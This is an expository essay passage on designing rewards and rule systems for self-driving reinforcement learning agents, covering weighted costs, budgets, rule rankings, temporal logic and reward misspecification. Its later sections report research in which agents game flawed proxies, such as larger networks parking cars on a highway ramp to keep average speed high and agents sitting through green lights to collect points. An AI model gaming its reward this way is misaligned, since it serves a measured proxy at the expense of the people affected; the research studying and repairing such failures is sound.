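Some reasonable compromises never have the lowest total cost, whatever fixed weight is used. Suppose that in 25 minutes a few passers-by will push the van partly onto the verge, and the car could then get past with only 3 seconds across the line. This option is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option does better on one cost without doing worse on another. It costs $1{,}500+3w$, which is less than the cost of waiting only if $w$ is below 300, and less than the cost of crossing at once only if $w$ is above 500. No weight meets both conditions, so the car will never choose the compromise.

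A different formula can select the compromise. If the engineer divides each cost by its largest value and minimizes the larger of the two results, waiting and crossing both score 1 and the compromise scores 0.625. One could also object that the compromise isn't worth choosing, because a car that tosses a coin between waiting and crossing has an average delay of 1,200 seconds and spends an average of 3 seconds across the line, which is better than the compromise's 1,500 and 3. That reasoning suits the operator of a large fleet, who cares about averages, but each passenger gets either the full wait or the full crossing.

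Some methods look for the whole set of Pareto-optimal policies instead of fixing the weights in advance. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Constrained Q-learning* that somebody then has to pick one of these policies, which is also not trivial.

### Giving each cost its own budget

A constrained Markov decision process replaces the weights with a budget for each cost, so the engineer never has to compare seconds of delay with seconds spent across the line. Choosing the budgets can still be difficult. Roy and colleagues mention researchers who first had to train an agent without constraints to find the normal range of costs. They instead use only costs that are 1 when a behavior occurs and 0 otherwise. A budget is then the share of the time that the behavior may occur, which a designer can state directly.

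In experiments by Roy and colleagues, the agent could satisfy each of five such constraints separately. With all five at once, it satisfied them but stopped doing its task, because it had settled into a trivial behavior that it could hardly leave without breaking a constraint. When the researchers added another constraint, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of runs, it met every requirement. It learned faster when the multiplier on this constraint could also increase the weight of the main reward. Budgets therefore worked better than the weight search, but only after the designers noticed that reaching the goal needed a budget too.

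For the car behind the van, a budget of zero for crossing the line means waiting 40 minutes. If the engineer also requires the car to arrive within ten minutes of schedule on every trip, no policy can satisfy both constraints. The usual training procedure does not report this. While the car waits, the multiplier on delay rises until crossing scores better, and once the car crosses, the multiplier on the line rises until waiting scores better. The car alternates between the two while both multipliers grow without limit. Roy and colleagues produced a simple version of this failure by requiring their agent never to touch the ground. The multiplier kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed. Bounding the multipliers kept training stable, but the requirement remained impossible to meet.

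A small positive budget removes the contradiction. If the car meets a broken-down van on one trip in a thousand, an average of 0.006 seconds across the line per trip is just enough to pass every van. The agent will use this budget wherever a second across the line saves the most time. Passing a broken-down van saves 400 seconds of delay for each second across the line, while overtaking a slow tractor might save 10, so the agent correctly gives priority to the vans. But if the car meets a van on only one trip in ten thousand, nine tenths of the budget is left over. The agent can maximize its reward by using the rest to overtake tractors illegally, about once in every 1,100 trips. In a city with more breakdowns than the engineer expected, the budget runs out and some cars stay stuck behind vans. These problems arise because the engineer wanted to limit the reasons for crossing the line, but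 the budget limits how often the car crosses it.

A car can also create its own conflict by planning too late. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that starts to overtake a long truck shortly before a no-overtaking sign. The maneuver is legal until the car reaches the sign, but by then it has no room to return to its lane. Kalweit and colleagues show the same effect in a toy problem with one forbidden state. An agent that ignores the rule earns 3. An agent that is blocked from forbidden actions only at the moment of acting has already taken the wrong branch and earns 1. An agent that takes the rule into account throughout learning earns 2, the best legal result. Similarly, a car that stops right behind the van may have no room to steer around it.

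### Ranking the rules

Censi and colleagues rank the rules instead. Each rule is a function $r$ that gives each possible outcome $x$ a number $r(x)$, which is zero if the outcome complies with the rule and grows with the violation. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which $x$ does better. If every rule ranks above or below every other, this works like alphabetical order, and a lower rule matters only when the two outcomes tie on every rule above it.

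Unlike a set of budgets, a rulebook always leaves the car at least one option, because it compares outcomes without excluding any. If every outcome is bad, the car takes the least bad one. For this to work, rules have to measure how bad a violation is. For example, the rule against hitting people measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so braking still reduces the violation when the car cannot avoid a collision.

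The ranking can leave some pairs of rules unordered. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, an obstacle blocks part of the lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past inside the lane, or cross the lane boundary to give the obstacle more room. If getting past ranks above both lane keeping and clearance, then squeezing past and crossing are each better than stopping, but neither is better than the other until somebody ranks lane keeping against clearance. The planning software for nuTonomy's test car produced a path across the boundary under one ranking and a path inside the lane under the other. Engineers can also rank groups of rules instead of single rules. Censi and colleagues expected about a dozen groups for their 200 rules, which leaves 66 pairs to rank instead of 19,900.

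Ranking handles the broken-down van worse than a weighted sum does, because even the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs the largest violation of a lower one. The size of a violation counts only within a single rule. If not crossing the line ranks above avoiding delay, the car waits behind the van for 40 minutes, and would wait 40 hours. If avoiding delay ranks higher, the car crosses the line to save three seconds behind a bus that is about to leave.

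The engineer can repair this by adding a rule that measures only the delay beyond 60 seconds and ranking it above the rule against crossing the line. The car then waits behind the bus and drives around the van. But once the delay passes 60 seconds, the new rule overrides the line rule, however long the crossing is. To avoid a delay of 61 seconds, the car would drive on the wrong side of the road past half a kilometer of stationary traffic. With a weighted sum and a $w$ of 100, the car would make a 6-second crossing to save 10 minutes, but would make a 12-second one only if it saved 20 minutes.

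An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows how ranking costs can lead to a more severe crash. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead of the car, one in its lane and one in the opposite lane, and the car cannot stop in time. If all collisions count the same, the car swerves into the opposite lane because this gives it more distance to slow down before the impact. If collisions for which the car is at fault rank higher, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle ahead harder, with no limit in the ranking on how much more severe the impact can be.

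Rulebooks do not eliminate weights either. Two rules of equal rank can conflict, and Censi and colleagues allow engineers to merge them into a weighted sum. When their planner changed lanes near an intersection, the path it chose depended on the weight they had given to sharp turns.

More recent work lets the order depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for self-driving cars, sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance, progress and comfort, and reorders the groups from one scenario to another. For an ambulance on duty, for example, progress may rank above road compliance, so the ambulance can drive against traffic. *DriveCombo* (2026) tests whether AI models can work out such priorities themselves. In one of its questions, a driver can either keep a steady speed and lane to avoid confusing other traffic or pull over for an ambulance, and the correct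 answer is to pull over. Reordering is more flexible than a fixed ranking, but the engineer has to foresee which situations call for a different order. Censi and colleagues regard every priority below human safety as open to debate, and they want public regulation to settle the ones that concern safety and liability.

### Writing the exceptions into the rule

Another way to deal with the van is to change the rule so that crossing the line is not a violation when the lane is blocked. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) describe this approach in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of research on traffic law for self-driving cars. The base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and a layer of exceptions permits it to pass a stalled vehicle cautiously. A program that monitors the car can then distinguish a justified crossing from an ordinary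 violation.

Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. Let $\mathbf{G}$ mean "at every moment" and $\mathbf{H}_{[0,60]}$ mean "throughout the last 60 seconds." On a street with a solid line, the rule could be

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{cross}\rightarrow(\mathbf{H}_{[0,60]}\,\text{blocked}\;\wedge\;\text{clear})\big).$$

In words, the car may cross only if its lane has been blocked for a full minute and the opposite lane is clear. Waiting is useful because the car doesn't know how long the van will stay, and a van making a quick delivery may well leave within the minute. A weighted sum or a rulebook that compares known outcomes would need a forecast of the van's departure to justify the wait.

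Each word in the formula still needs a definition. If the car passes the van at 20 km/h, it covers 33 m in 6 seconds, while an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 83 m, so "clear" has to mean that the lane is empty for at least 117 m. Morignot and Nashashibi's exception uses a symbolic driver emotion: a car that has waited long enough becomes "nervous" and may cross if the opposite lane is clear. They left the length of the wait to psychologists. Their companion rule lets a nervous car drive along the sidewalk and, as printed, does not require the sidewalk to be clear. Presumably they would have added that condition before letting a car use the rule, but the omission shows how easily a handwritten exception can permit too much.

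When there are many rules, their exceptions must also be ranked. A project in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) translated Queensland's overtaking rules into defeasible logic, in which contrary evidence can defeat a rule and a list of superiority relations determines which rule takes precedence. This list is also a ranking, but it ranks particular rules against each other instead of ordering the whole traffic code.

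Some logics also measure how well a trajectory satisfies a rule. For example, a rule might require that the gap to the car ahead never fall below 20 m. Signal temporal logic scores this rule by the smallest value of the gap minus 20, so if the gap shrinks to 18 m, the score is −2. The standard way to combine several rules is to take the lowest score. If the car also exceeds the speed limit by 3 m/s, the combined score is −3, and the short gap doesn't affect it. If the engineer measures the gap in centimeters, the combined score becomes −200 regardless of the speeding. The choice of units therefore still sets an exchange rate between the rules.

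Formalizing a rule also exposes what the law leaves out. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) translated German rules for dual carriageways and found gaps in the legal definitions. Recordings of real traffic helped fill them but showed that human drivers break the formal rules to varying degrees. For instance, Germany requires drivers to keep a "sufficient" distance. According to Manas and colleagues, one research group turned this into a number using court decisions and the rule of thumb that the gap in meters should be half the speedometer reading. At 100 km/h that is 50 m, or 1.8 seconds.

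A strict rule can also become impossible to obey. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) considers a car that is about to hit the vehicle in front through no fault of its own. It argues that designers cannot build a controller to fulfill an impossible duty, so it replaces the duty not to hit anyone with a duty not to cause a collision deliberately, which the car can always obey. But once the collision is certain, the revised duty does not favor hitting the other vehicle at 10 km/h over hitting it at 50, whereas a graded rule like Censi and colleagues' does.

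Many current automated driving systems may have no legal priorities to put in order. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) monitored 20 systems at a national competition in China, on real roads with simulated traffic. It inferred from their violations, not from their code, that many seem to treat other road users mainly as physical objects to avoid, without representing who has the right of way.

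### Can a single reward express all of this?

Reinforcement learning normally assumes the reward hypothesis, which Roy and colleagues describe as the idea that all tasks could be defined as maximizing a single scalar function. Requirements that conflict, have exceptions and differ in rank are an obvious challenge to this idea.

The reward hypothesis holds up better than one might expect. Training with multipliers turns a set of budgets into one number, the reward minus the weighted costs. A single number can also preserve a ranking of requirements. Berducci and Grosu score their agents by giving 1 for meeting all safety requirements, 1/2 for reaching the target and up to 1/4 for comfort. Success and comfort together are worth at most 3/4, so they can't make up for an unsafe run. Berducci and Grosu do argue that linear combinations can't capture how requirements depend on one another, for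 example when comfort should matter more as the agent nears its target. But they solve this by multiplying the scores, which still produces a single number. Their argument is against adding costs, which the reward hypothesis doesn't require.

Other objections concern what any scalar reward can express. The best policy under a constraint may be partly random, as on the grid with the soft budget. No reward for individual states and actions makes such a policy the only optimal one.

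*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) raises another difficulty, which is that some rules depend on the past. The rule about waiting a minute behind the van needs a timer in the state, and so would a waiver for cars that have recently moved into the gap.

A single number cannot represent a strict order of priority among continuous quantities. Suppose a score ranked outcomes by time across the line and used delay only to break ties. For each possible time, the scores for delays between zero and one hour would span an interval, and the intervals for different times could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as possible times. There are more real numbers than fractions, so no such score exists.

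The proof doesn't apply if measurements are rounded. If the car measures its time across the line in tenths of a second and no delay lasts more than a day, a weight of one million per second is enough, because a tenth of a second across the line then adds 100,000 to the sum and a day's delay adds only 86,400. This works for two ranks, but if a dozen ranks each needed a similar factor over the next, the top weight would be $10^{66}$ times the bottom one. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so any violation near the top would make the sum too large to register the lower ranks.

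Roy and colleagues' own objection is more modest. They accept that a suitable reward may exist for every task, but doubt that it is always simple enough for a person to write. The van example supports this doubt. Most drivers could describe the right behavior in one sentence: wait a minute, then go around if the road is clear. An engineer would have to work backward from that sentence to the weights to express it as a weighted sum.

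## What happens when a norm is left out of the cost function?

Weights, budgets and rankings all apply to a list of rules, and an engineer facing 200 of them will probably forget some and fail to put numbers on others. Where no rule applies, the agent may not drive sensibly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. Its example is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock the vase over, even for a tiny advantage.

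In a CMDP, omitting a cost is the same as giving it an unlimited budget, so its multiplier stays at zero. Suppose a car loses one point for every second of travel, and its costs cover collisions and speeding but not blocking a side street. In a slow queue, it can leave the entrance to the side street clear, or close the gap, which gets it home half a second sooner but traps the drivers in the side street for two minutes. The agent closes the gap, and it would do the same to save a hundredth of a second, or if one of the trapped vehicles were an ambulance. The highway agents drove off the road to keep their distance for the same reason, because no cost covered leaving the road.

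Some omissions do no harm. An agent with a cost for collisions will keep some distance from trucks even if its cost function doesn't mention them. A reward for speed doesn't discourage using a turn signal, since signaling takes no time, but nothing encourages it either, so the agent may signal at random. Most harmful omissions involve a norm that competes with the listed goals for something scarce, usually time or road space.

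### When the listed goals use up what the others need

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about this competition in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, $s_1,\dots,s_L$, and the designer's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. Limited resources impose the constraint $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also rises with each attribute. (This $C$ measures resource use and is not a CMDP cost function.) Once the resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute $s_i$ also has a minimum value, $b_i$. The agent maximizes a proxy for $U$ that depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes.

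Suppose a highway merge lets 20 cars through per minute, $x$ from the main road and $y$ from the ramp. A main-road car gets through every $60/x$ seconds and a ramp car every $60/y$ seconds. The designer wants both intervals to be short, so $U=-60/x-60/y$, but the proxy includes only the main-road interval.

| Cars per minute, main road / ramp | Main-road interval (in the proxy) | Ramp interval (left out) | Sum |
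|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 15 | 12 s | 4 s | 16 s |
| 10 / 10 | 6 s | 6 s | 12 s |
| 15 / 5 | 4 s | 12 s | 16 s |
| 19 / 1 | 3.16 s | 60 s | 63 s |
| 19.9 / 0.1 | 3.02 s | 600 s | 603 s |

If the merge starts at 5 and 15, optimizing the proxy helps at first, because the main road was moving too slowly, but it does harm past the even split. The last step in the table shortens the main-road interval by a seventh of a second and lengthens the ramp interval by nine minutes.

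According to the theorem, an agent that raises any incomplete, continuous, strictly increasing proxy to its limit ends up with a utility of $u$ or less, however low $u$ is, under two conditions. The first is that, for any utility level $u$, the feasible states with $U(s)\ge u$ form a compact set, which here means one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, nobody can push an attribute indefinitely far in either direction without running out of resources or dropping below $u$. The second is that some attribute missing from the proxy has a floor $b_k$ below a threshold that depends on $u$. Without the first condition, the guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

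To prove this, suppose the designer will accept a sum of up to about 63 seconds. Among the splits within this limit, 19 and 1 has the best proxy value. Moving another half a car per minute from the ramp to the main road improves the proxy again, from 3.16 to 3.08 seconds, but doubles the ramp interval to two minutes. The best acceptable split is never the best split for the proxy, so an agent that keeps optimizing must leave the acceptable region. The same argument works for a limit of ten minutes or a day, because compactness guarantees that a best acceptable split exists and the floor is low enough that the ramp's share can still be cut. If a traffic signal reserved five places a minute for the ramp, the agent would have to stop at 15 and 5, where the sum is no worse than at the start.

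Driving fits part of this model. Road space and time are scarce, and returns diminish because the first few meters of distance behind a truck matter more than the fiftieth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns per unit of resource are enough to meet the first condition, given some technical assumptions.

Other assumptions fit less well. More of an attribute is not always better, because a following distance of 500 m in dry weather would hold up traffic. Attributes can also support one another in ways the model leaves out. A car that crashes doesn't reach its destination, so even a reward for progress alone gives some protection against crashes. Some harms are also limited, since drivers stuck on a ramp will eventually force their way in. Training usually stops before the proxy reaches its limit, and the theorem does not establish where the harm begins. It gives good reason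 to expect that harder optimization will eventually hurt an unlisted norm, but it can't be used to estimate how much harm a particular car will do.

### What larger networks did at a merge

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes an experiment in a traffic simulator where most cars followed a standard model of human driving. A reinforcement learning agent controlled the acceleration of automated cars joining the highway from a ramp. The true objective was a short average commute with little acceleration. The proxy replaced commute time with average speed, which seems nearly equivalent. Agents with small neural networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the average speed high because no car on the highway had to slow down.

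Keeping a car from merging can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 23 m/s. If it stays put, 20 cars travel at 25 m/s and one at zero, for an average of 23.8 m/s. The stuck car counts as a single zero however long it waits, even though its commute time keeps growing. The proxy, average speed, includes the ramp car but leaves out how long anyone has to wait.

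Pan and colleagues tried three other traffic proxies. One penalized lane changes too lightly and another measured speed only near the merge, and both also led to worse results on the true objective. The third penalized acceleration too lightly and did no harm. Across all their environments, which included epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game, five of nine flawed proxies led to harm. A flawed reward therefore does not always produce bad behavior, even in a capable agent.

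In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Because of it, good behavior from a small network is weak evidence that a larger one will behave well. They also tested detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71% for the average-speed proxy at the merge, where chance is 50%, and each fell below 60% on at least one task.

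A simpler check, correlating the proxy with the true reward, would have worked better at the merge. Most of the proxies had a positive correlation, even where optimizing them did harm, but the average-speed proxy had a negative one. An engineer who measured commute times in a few dozen runs could have noticed the problem, which made this failure one of the easier ones in the paper to catch.

These experiments are several years old and used deliberately wrong proxies. The network that the researchers trusted to behave well with the average-speed proxy had only four hidden units. Later work, such as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), tests remedies in the same environments, so how often deployed driving systems fail this way is still an open question.

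### Why contracts survive their gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract that specifies a payment for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have long considered such contracts practically impossible. The parties cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and a court cannot enforce a term about something that nobody can verify. The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are also routine and largely unavoidable, even for careful engineers.

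Incomplete contracts still work because courts and custom supply the missing terms, and both parties know this when they sign. Suppose a worker's contract pays her for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention vases. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it. If she broke it, a court might make her pay for the damage, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel guilty. Nothing supplies the missing terms for a reinforcement learning agent. An agent that saves time by never letting anybody merge earns a higher reward, and the horns and complaints that a taxi driver would have to put up with don't reduce it.

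This contrast is slightly overstated for commercial cars. A regulator can fine the operator, who can then change the reward, so some social pressure reaches the agent. But it arrives late, and only for behavior that somebody notices and reports.

Economics also suggests weakening the incentive for whatever is easy to measure, which doesn't require anyone to write the missing norm in full. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores tend to teach to the test, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to driving, where it is easy to reward arriving quickly but hard to reward accommodating other drivers. At the merge, the engineer could stop rewarding main-road traffic beyond 15 cars a minute. But a teacher on a fixed salary presumably still wants the pupils to learn, whereas the agent has no incentive to give the remaining five places to the ramp.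 The remedy therefore also needs some reward for cooperation, even an unreliable one, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include one in their version.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If omissions are inevitable, the agent could at least stop taking the written reward literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted, written with particular test situations in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights in the written reward, $w^*$ the weights that would express what the designer really wants, and $\tilde M$ the environment the designer had in mind. The method assumes that

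$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big),$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a trajectory $\xi$, such as time spent on grass, and the average is over the trajectories that the written reward produces in $\tilde M$. Designers are thus more likely to write rewards that work well where they test them, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they do so. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

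In the experiments, the reward was written for a grid with grass, dirt and a target, and the agent then had to cross a new grid that was 5% lava. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behavior in the first grid, so the written reward gave no evidence of what that weight should be. An agent that planned for the worst weight in a sample of plausible ones entered the lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It did worse when it had to identify terrain with a classifier that could label lava only as grass, dirt or target.

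This approach suits norms that made no difference in the designer's tests. The norms about trucks and heavy traffic are different, because any serious road test would include both. Suppose the agent starts with a 50% probability that the designer cares about the gap behind trucks. The designer could have written a reward with or without a term for that gap. If the tests included no trucks, both rewards would have produced the same driving, so the agent learns nothing from the missing term and the probability stays at 50%.

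Now suppose the tests did include trucks, and a designer who cares would value the better driving at 2 units. With $\beta=1$, such a designer omits the term with probability $1/(1+e^2)\approx 0.12$, while an indifferent designer omits it with probability 0.5. The omission therefore lowers the probability that the designer cares to 19%, or to below 1% with $\beta=3$. If the designer omitted the term by mistake, an agent that assumes a more competent designer will be more confident that the omission was deliberate.

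Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will miss good surprises, and that the method fails if no candidate reward comes close to the true one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that the method assumes the written reward already produces nearly optimal behavior, which it does not in the environments they took from Pan and colleagues.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* by Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) does without a model of the designer. It assumes only that the true reward has a correlation $r$ with the written one in the situations that a given reference policy visits, and it trains the agent for the worst true reward that fits. Let $g$ be the new policy's average written reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and let $\chi^2$ measure how differently the two policies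 spend their time. The true reward then improves by at least

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

standard deviations. With $r=0.8$, $g=1$ and $\chi^2=2$, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2. If the new policy strays further and $\chi^2$ is 5, the bound is −0.4, so the agent could do worse than the reference. In five test environments, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that also penalizes straying from the reference policy.

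The guarantee applies only if the agent avoids situations that the reference policy never visits, because the true reward there could be anything. If the reference is a considerate human driver, one such situation is parking on the ramp while there is room to merge. The protection then comes from the driver's habits, and the written reward still contains nothing about ramps.

### Penalizing side effects

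Another option is to penalize any change to the environment, whether or not the designer intended it. Amodei and colleagues discuss several versions. Penalizing differences from the initial state would give the agent a reason to prevent changes that other people make. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing avoids that problem, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot holding a heavy box or a car traveling at 100 km/h. The penalty also depends on how the designer measures change, since a spinning fan can count as constantly changing or as not changing at all. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, concluded that such measures needed further research before they could handle large, changing environments.

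At the merge, a side-effect penalty could even favor failing to merge. If the baseline is traffic without the agent's car, staying on the ramp affects the highway least, while merging makes other drivers brake. Letting another driver in is also a side effect, though a welcome one. Amodei and colleagues recognize this problem and describe avoiding side effects as a substitute for the real aim of not harming other people's interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield object that even breaking a vase is sometimes acceptable, for example if the robot that breaks it is carrying medical equipment that patients urgently need.

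Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain if the agent holds every unlisted attribute constant. But somebody has to know which attributes those are, and holding them constant can rule out improvements. If 5 cars a minute come from the main road and 15 from the ramp, or one every 4 seconds, holding the ramp interval constant leaves the main road no room to improve, although an even split would be better overall. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) argues that the agent needs feedback from users, because how much of the task to sacrifice depends on what they will tolerate.

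### Correcting the objective as omissions appear

The designer can also expect the first objective to be wrong and plan to revise it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work if the proxy always lists the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, and the agent wastes nothing. With 5 cars a minute on the main road and 15 on the ramp, one more place is worth about $60/5^2=2.4$ seconds to the main road and $60/15^2\approx 0.27$ seconds to the ramp, so the proxy should list the main road. At 10 cars a minute on each, the values are equal, and the designer should stop the agent. To know when to stop it, the designer has to watch the ramp, which the proxy omits.

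The agent must also change things slowly enough for the designer to react. The sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues found make this difficult. An engineer who replaces a small network with a larger one may go from a car that merges to one that parks, with no intermediate behavior as a warning.

Engineers already revise traffic rewards by hand. *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* (2024) found that policies rewarded only for smoothing stop-and-go traffic broke down in less constrained settings, and it added reward terms for speed and headway. Recent rewards for merging also account for the ramp. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalizes queues in the acceleration lane as well as on the main road, and *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) measures average speed separately for the highway and the merging lane and adds a penalty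 for waiting. Such terms would probably have removed most of the incentive to park on the ramp, but designers have to anticipate the problem to include them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate the revision. Their method keeps the written reward and learns a correction from comparisons between the current policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy. Where the written reward ranks two trajectories wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the worse one, because it assumes that flawed rewards usually score bad behavior too highly. On the benchmark from Pan and colleagues, it needed far fewer comparisons than methods that learn a reward from scratch. However, the comparisons were simulated, so the experiments do not test whether a person watching the traffic would notice the car on the ramp.

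## How well do hand-written driving rewards work in practice?

The failures at the merge came from rewards that researchers had made wrong on purpose. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) examined rewards that engineers had intended to work. Knox and colleagues gathered 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and chose 10 for close study. Only one of the 10 fully described its learning problem, so they asked the other research teams for the missing details. They then applied eight sanity checks, most of which require only the reward function, not a trained agent. The rewards they examined are now at least five years old, but the checks apply equally well to new ones.

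### A crash halfway or a parked car

Knox and colleagues compared the total reward a car would earn in two cases. In the first, it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays parked, which any sensible person would prefer. They could estimate both totals for nine of the 10 rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total.

Such a reward is easy to write by accident. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometer and subtracts 3 points for a collision. On a 10 km trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 5 − 3 = 2 points, and a parked car scores 0. Raising the penalty to 6 corrects the ranking on this trip, but on a 20 km trip a car that crashes halfway scores 10 − 6 = 4 points, again more than the parked car.

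The two rewards that passed still had to face a harder test, which finds the crash rate at which driving is worth no more than staying parked. Let $G$ be the total reward for a drive, and suppose that a trip succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. Driving and parking are worth the same when

$$G_{\text{idle}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

At that value of $p$, the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every crash, and it covers half a trip before crashing. If a full trip has length $L$, then

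$$\text{km per collision}=\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\Big)\times L.$$

With a penalty of 20 points and 10 km trips, a crash halfway totals −15 points, so $p$ is 0.6. At that rate, the car completes an average of 1.5 trips per crash and drives 20 km between crashes. When a reward pays one point per kilometer and nothing for parking, the penalty in points always equals this break-even distance in kilometers. US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, according to figures quoted in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). The penalty would have to be 829,000 points for driving to score better than parking only when the car is safer than that.

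Under all nine rewards, a car could crash more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score as well as a parked car. Under the strictest reward, it could crash 2,000 times as often. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, which Knox and colleagues made by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37 to allow for alcohol. But it would have to be off by a factor of 2,000 for even one reward to meet that standard. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The calculation also adds up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted later rewards in training.

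### Rewarding good habits

Thirteen of the 19 publications used reward shaping, rewarding behavior that the designer thinks will lead to good outcomes in addition to the outcomes themselves. Their agents received more reward for staying near the center of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles, not changing lanes or, in one case, steering straight at all times. Knox and colleagues call this classification subjective and counted two more publications as arguable cases.

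Shaping a reward to encourage good driving habits is risky because those habits are sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but they require the designer to keep the shaping terms separate from the true reward. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping described such a separation.

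Under this definition, a term for leaving room behind trucks would probably count as shaping too. If the extra room matters only because it prevents crashes, an accurate collision penalty should make the term unnecessary. But passengers may feel uneasy close behind a truck, and the truck's driver may want to be able to see the car. Knox and colleagues say a driving reward should measure, among other things, passengers' experience and effects on people in other vehicles. A term that measured those effects directly would belong in the true reward, but the gap is only an indirect measure of them.

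All eight teams that described their design process had worked by trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. This probably explains why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes, since a designer would notice a car driving in circles to collect points. However, the resulting reward may suit only the algorithm, training time and roads that the designer used. A missing norm also stays missing unless somebody watching the agent notices the problem, and they are much less likely to notice a short gap behind a truck than a car going in circles.

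### Why engineers keep the collision penalty small

One practical argument for lenient penalties is that harsh ones can keep an agent from ever learning to drive. An untrained agent might crash every 100 m. If the reward is one point per kilometer, any collision penalty above 0.1 points makes parking the better choice. *DriveMind* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the reward included penalties but nothing for progress, and a standard training method produced cars that hardly moved. Another reward in its comparison combined an incentive for smooth driving with large safety penalties, and the resulting cars were comfortable but often too cautious.

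Knox and colleagues reply that the agent can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Alternatively, the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves. The multiplier in constrained training follows almost the opposite schedule, because it rises fastest when the agent crashes most. An engineer using constrained training may therefore need to start with a generous budget and tighten it later.

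### Paying only for route completion

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a car with a much simpler reward. Let $RC_t$ be the percentage of the route that the car completes in time step $t$. The reward is

$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i p_{t,i}-T.$$

Each factor $p_{t,i}$ is 1 while the car obeys a soft rule and falls below 1 when it doesn't. The soft rules cover driving outside the permitted lanes, distance from the lane center, speeding, time to collision and comfort. Six events end the run: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying from the route and standing still for more than 90 seconds. The terminal penalty $T$ is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the other four.

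The alternative was the reward from Roach, a popular driving agent for the simulator CARLA. Roach's reward gives the car points for matching a target speed, position and orientation. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a waiting car earns the full speed reward. Jaeger and colleagues found that some agents learned to sit through a short green light and collect more points at the next red. Under the reward Jaeger and colleagues designed, a route is worth 100 points however long it takes, so waiting earns nothing.

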